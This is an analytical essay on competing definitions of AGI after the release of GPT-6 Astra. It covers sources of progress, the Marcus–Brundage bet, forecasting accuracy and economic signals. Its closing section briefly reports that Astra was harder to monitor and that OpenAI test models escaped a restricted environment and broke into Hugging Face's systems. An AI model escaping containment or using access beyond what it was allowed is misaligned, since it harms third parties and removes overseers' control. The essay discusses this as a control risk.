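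Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining by comparing open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). About half of these models' progress therefore seems to come from later training and reasoning. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading closed models follow the same pattern.

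### More computation or better methods?

Much of the improvement at every stage came from better methods, which let developers get the same result from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that this efficiency was rising about sixfold a year. If developers also use four times as much computation each year, the combined effect is the same as using 24 times as much with the old methods. Because the two factors multiply, we compare their logarithms, which gives better methods ln 6 ÷ ln 24, or 56%, of the gain.

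The share in this example is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold, the share would be 44%. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the true share is perhaps 60% to 80%.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so these Claude models used less than five times as much. That increase is small given that models went from making mistakes in school arithmetic to proving famous conjectures over the same period.

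Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to find and test better methods. Some methods are also useful only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design where each token uses only part of the network, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. We could credit the larger gain to either the design or the scale, and no calculation can determine how much each contributed.

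Size still makes a large difference among current models. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 did far worse than Claude Fable 5.2, although Anthropic presumably used many of the same methods for both. Their training and harnesses may also have differed, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone, but better methods alone have not made small models good at the benchmark's games.

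### Which versions have held up

Each side has made claims of different strength, and some of the stronger ones are no longer tenable:

| Position | Version the record has refuted | Version that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of scaling | Bigger pretraining runs were enough to produce adaptation, at the sizes developers had tried by 2025 | More computation at every stage, combined with better methods, keeps producing abilities that critics thought were far off |
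| Chollet | Efficient play in unfamiliar games is well beyond models of this kind | Pretraining needed something added to it, and models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer |
| LeCun | Small errors make any long answer hopeless if a model writes it token by token | Models that learn mostly from text understand physical scenes less well than people do |
| Sutton | A model that starts from human text can't find anything people didn't already know | A model that stops learning at release can't master a new job as people do |
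| Marcus | Better language models won't build symbolic models of a new environment | Nobody has shown that this ability is robust in open-ended work |

If OpenAI turns out to have built special machinery for symbols into Astra, Marcus was right about more than the table shows. Some of Sutton's supporters draw the strong version listed in the table from his argument, but he needn't accept it. Researchers have barely tested his claim about lasting learning.

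The evidence also shows whether abilities arrived much more clearly than it shows why. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI's models went from failing at ARC-AGI-3 to mastering it. During that time, the company was improving its pretraining, its reinforcement learning and the way its models store what they have learned. OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed by running the intermediate versions on the same games, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

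## How does the choice of criterion change verdicts and forecasts?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

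Their other remarks don't give a criterion. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is a claim about public opinion.

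In March, Huang said that AGI meant being able to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention that criterion in September, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until somebody did it. Huang has a financial interest in the announcement because Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra.

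The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, but had little evidence for some of them. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other models' achievements. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

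### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas now defends this claim by separating generality from level of ability, as Morris and colleagues do. He says the first large language models were general even though they could barely produce coherent text. Predicting the next word is a specialised task, but doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

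In people, language and reasoning are more separate. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do maths, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division, and that users can ask them for an open-ended range of things. This is a good argument that the models are broad but a weaker one that they can adapt, because a model can't necessarily do everything users ask of it.

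In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further and argued that current models have human-level intelligence. They pointed out that no person is perfect or competent in every field, so a machine needn't be to count as intelligent. They would infer a machine's intelligence from what it does, as we do with other people. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on Gary Marcus's blog, objects that Chen and his colleagues mistake performance on individual tasks for intelligence and change what AGI has historically meant.

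The objection about performance is stronger than the one about history, because skill is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. But the reply also describes models as making "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations", and a system that fits this description might still solve new problems. As for history, the people who first adopted the term never agreed on a threshold. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

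Goertzel has used Astra and says that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint isn't much of an argument against AGI, since a machine that could do everything a capable person can do would meet most definitions. The complaint about creativity is more serious. Mathematicians called some of OpenAI's October proofs deeply creative, but an unreleased model produced them, so Goertzel could be right about Astra.

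Two Australian researchers rejected Brockman's claim for different reasons in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh said he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, given the easy questions that leading models still get wrong. Rebecca Johnson said that no definition is stable enough to support the claim. If she is right, no definition can support a confident denial either. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

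### Who moved the goalposts?

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts from AGI to superintelligence, using Marcus as its example. Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is based on ten human abilities, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, some of which hardly anyone can do. The timing weakens Forrester's accusation. Marcus chose the harder of the two standards, but he had agreed to the bet in December 2024, before the ten-ability definition came out in 2025 and before he saw Astra.

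Forrester judged Astra by criteria it had published in August 2025, which defined AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating, and building tools. Forrester gave Astra credit for building tools because it had written software libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. It barely gave Astra credit for learning, because what Astra learned disappeared at the end of a run. Collaboration was the weakest of the three.

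Forrester sensibly fixed its criteria in advance, but its verdict depends on the lowest of its four stages. A system can reach that stage by being effective in a specific domain under close supervision. It could do so without being autonomous or working across domains, and so without meeting Forrester's own definition of AGI.

When a machine passes a test, sceptics often reply that the pass may show the test was faulty. This reply is legitimate, because a pass is evidence about both the machine and the test. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model has general intelligence, and that a model with general intelligence would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If a model without it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate from 10% to 67%. If practising similar tasks would let such a model pass 45% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate only to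 18%.

The sceptic's reply is fair when there is separate evidence for the higher figure. Such evidence existed for Deep Blue, whose design was known, and for the ARC grid puzzles, because Gemini recognised their colour code without being told about it. Someone who decides that a test was easy only because a machine passed it has no such evidence. ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of this over ARC-AGI-3, because it said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

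Some criteria have also become easier to meet. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. It also describes the "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Many current definitions leave out physical work, and so does Marcus's bet.

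### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that doing eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that a machine had general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet is attractive to Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The money matters less than it seems, though, because both men have promised to donate their share whatever happens, so the winner only gets to choose the charities.

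A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems.

The judges' opinion is what counts, so the right-hand column below is only an estimate based on the closest evidence:

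| Task | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Uncertain, since models still misread some simple pictures |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it implies | Probably feasible, since a model can take in a whole novel at once |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts | Close, but models still make things up |
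| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Close for small turn-based games, uncertain for others |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably feasible, since software can check whether a case exists |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models can write the code, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No good evidence |
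| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No good evidence |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Arguable, because of the proofs in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible |

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence on the video game task, but those games wait for the player to move, while the bet covers "almost any" game. In July, before Astra came out, Mantell and Stewart introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game as they play it, and reported that the models struggled.

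To pass the proof task, a system must convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs and get all 20 right. The proofs may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that the system can connect to them by reading a limited number of extra pages. OpenAI's model converted many of its own October proofs, but converting other people's would be a fairer test.

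If AI manages the first six tasks and the proofs, Brundage will have seven and still need a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. His best hope is that the proof of the Navier–Stokes result or the Riemann hypothesis qualifies as such a discovery. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, whether the result changed how scientists think, and whether people played only a small part. The Navier–Stokes proof is probably the better candidate, because a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

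According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026, he said he knew of no success at any of them. That may be true if success means a formal demonstration, but it would be surprising if success only means that AI is able to do the task, especially for the novel and the proofs. In January 2025, long before AI proved any of these results, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

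A reader objected under the original post that producing prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries would show much more than AGI. The objection is right about a loss for Brundage, because almost nobody can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, yet ordinary people have general intelligence. A machine could therefore have general intelligence and still fail the bet, so failing would be weak evidence against it, although passing would be strong evidence for it.

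### The same machine, decades apart

The strictest criterion in a recent forecast requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May when this would happen (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

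The word "every" makes a big difference to the forecast. Suppose there are 100 such occupations, and AI has a 98% chance of reaching the standard in each of them by a certain year. If the chances were independent, it would reach the standard in all of them only about 13% of the time (0.98 to the hundredth power). They aren't independent, since a better model would improve at many jobs at once, but the criterion still isn't met until AI reaches the standard in the hardest occupation. A forecaster could therefore give 2050 as the date and still expect AI to surpass people in most office jobs much earlier.

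Other people have used much weaker criteria:

| Criterion | Who used it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Does things that nobody directly trained it to do | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Already met in 2023 |
| Effective in one domain under close supervision | Forrester | Already met in 2026 |
| Does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Patel | 2028 |
| Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Patel | 2032 |
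| Beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Superforecasters | 2047 |
| The same | Experts | 2050 |

These people also disagree about how fast AI is improving, so their different criteria don't explain the whole range of dates. Dwarkesh Patel's two dates are the cleanest comparison because he gave both at even odds in the same essay. They are four years apart, and only the criterion differs.

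Forecasters on Metaculus have long predicted when "weakly general" AI will arrive, using a list of milestones. Blockchain News reports that, according to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, leading models had met all of them by February 2026 except one involving a classic Atari game. With a weak criterion like this, the forecast is partly about when someone will choose to test a model on an old game under the right conditions. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by having their judges consider what is feasible.

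Chollet has shortened his timeline for AGI while keeping much the same idea of intelligence. In 2025 he said his estimate had fallen from about ten years to about five. Astra then mastered ARC-AGI-3 in about half the time he had expected. By his standard, AGI arrives when nobody can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Progress on one kind of game may be a poor guide to when that will happen, so Astra's result doesn't mean he should also halve his estimate for AGI.

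### Which progress did forecasters underestimate?

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but Todd estimates that they had reached $100 billion by July. These forecasts, one about a verifiable domain and the other about how much customers would pay, are evidence that people underestimated useful performance. The closest evidence about adaptation is Chollet's forecast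 for ARC-AGI-3, which also underestimated the speed of progress.

Cotra made the same mistake with software in January. *Hurtling through 2026* reports more mixed results for another set of forecasts. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, a year after models had failed its hardest problem. But no model could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play as good as one of the author's favourites. This fits the idea that progress is fastest where answers can be checked, though the comparison is uneven because the Olympiad problem was at the low end of the author's expectations and the game was at the high end.

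Broad claims have done worse than specific ones. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but a newer OpenAI model solved one nine months later. Victor Taelin predicted AGI by the end of 2025, defining it as the ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. His company missed the date, but the best models of 2026 have almost certainly met his definition.

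So the record is a good reason to shorten forecasts about mathematics, software and revenue. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will learn a job over several months or show good judgement in research, because few forecasts about those abilities have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may again have underestimated the speed of progress, and it answered before Astra came out. But its criterion also includes occupations where nobody can check the work quickly, so we can't correct its dates by assuming they are as wrong as the forecasts for FrontierMath.

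### Jobs, science and control

A definition of intelligence is less useful for predicting what will happen to jobs than figures on employment and pay. *zeshen's shortform* quotes a bet that depends on outcomes such as the wage advantage of college graduates, the share of income going to the top 1%, and how far median household income falls behind the mean. People can settle the bet without deciding whether a machine is intelligent. However, such figures change slowly, and recessions or new laws can affect them too.

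Interest rates are an earlier signal. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a percentage point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth by ten points, real rates should rise by about ten points. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres. Two economists at MIT found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major AI releases. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon, but investors can underestimate AI, as superforecasters did.

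A useful criterion for whether AI can do a job should also count the time people spend supervising it. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A benchmark might record this as a completed task even though an employer would have saved very little.

The best criterion for scientific progress is whether AI produces discoveries that experts wanted and didn't have. By this criterion, AI has already transformed parts of mathematics. The system doesn't need to learn as efficiently as a child or be able to run a law office. It also doesn't matter that OpenAI used one model for the Navier–Stokes proof and another to help check it, although using two models matters a great deal to the claim that Astra is AGI. Fields that depend on experiments need their own evidence, because an idea for a drug isn't a discovery until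 the drug works.

Loss of human control depends on other abilities, such as breaking into computers, acting without permission and avoiding detection. A system could have these and still be unable to learn a new trade. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reported that OpenAI also acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor. In July, before Astra came out, the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

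People who worry about control therefore need to act before a machine meets a strict definition of AGI. The day Huang said AGI had arrived and promised 400,000 more chips, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).
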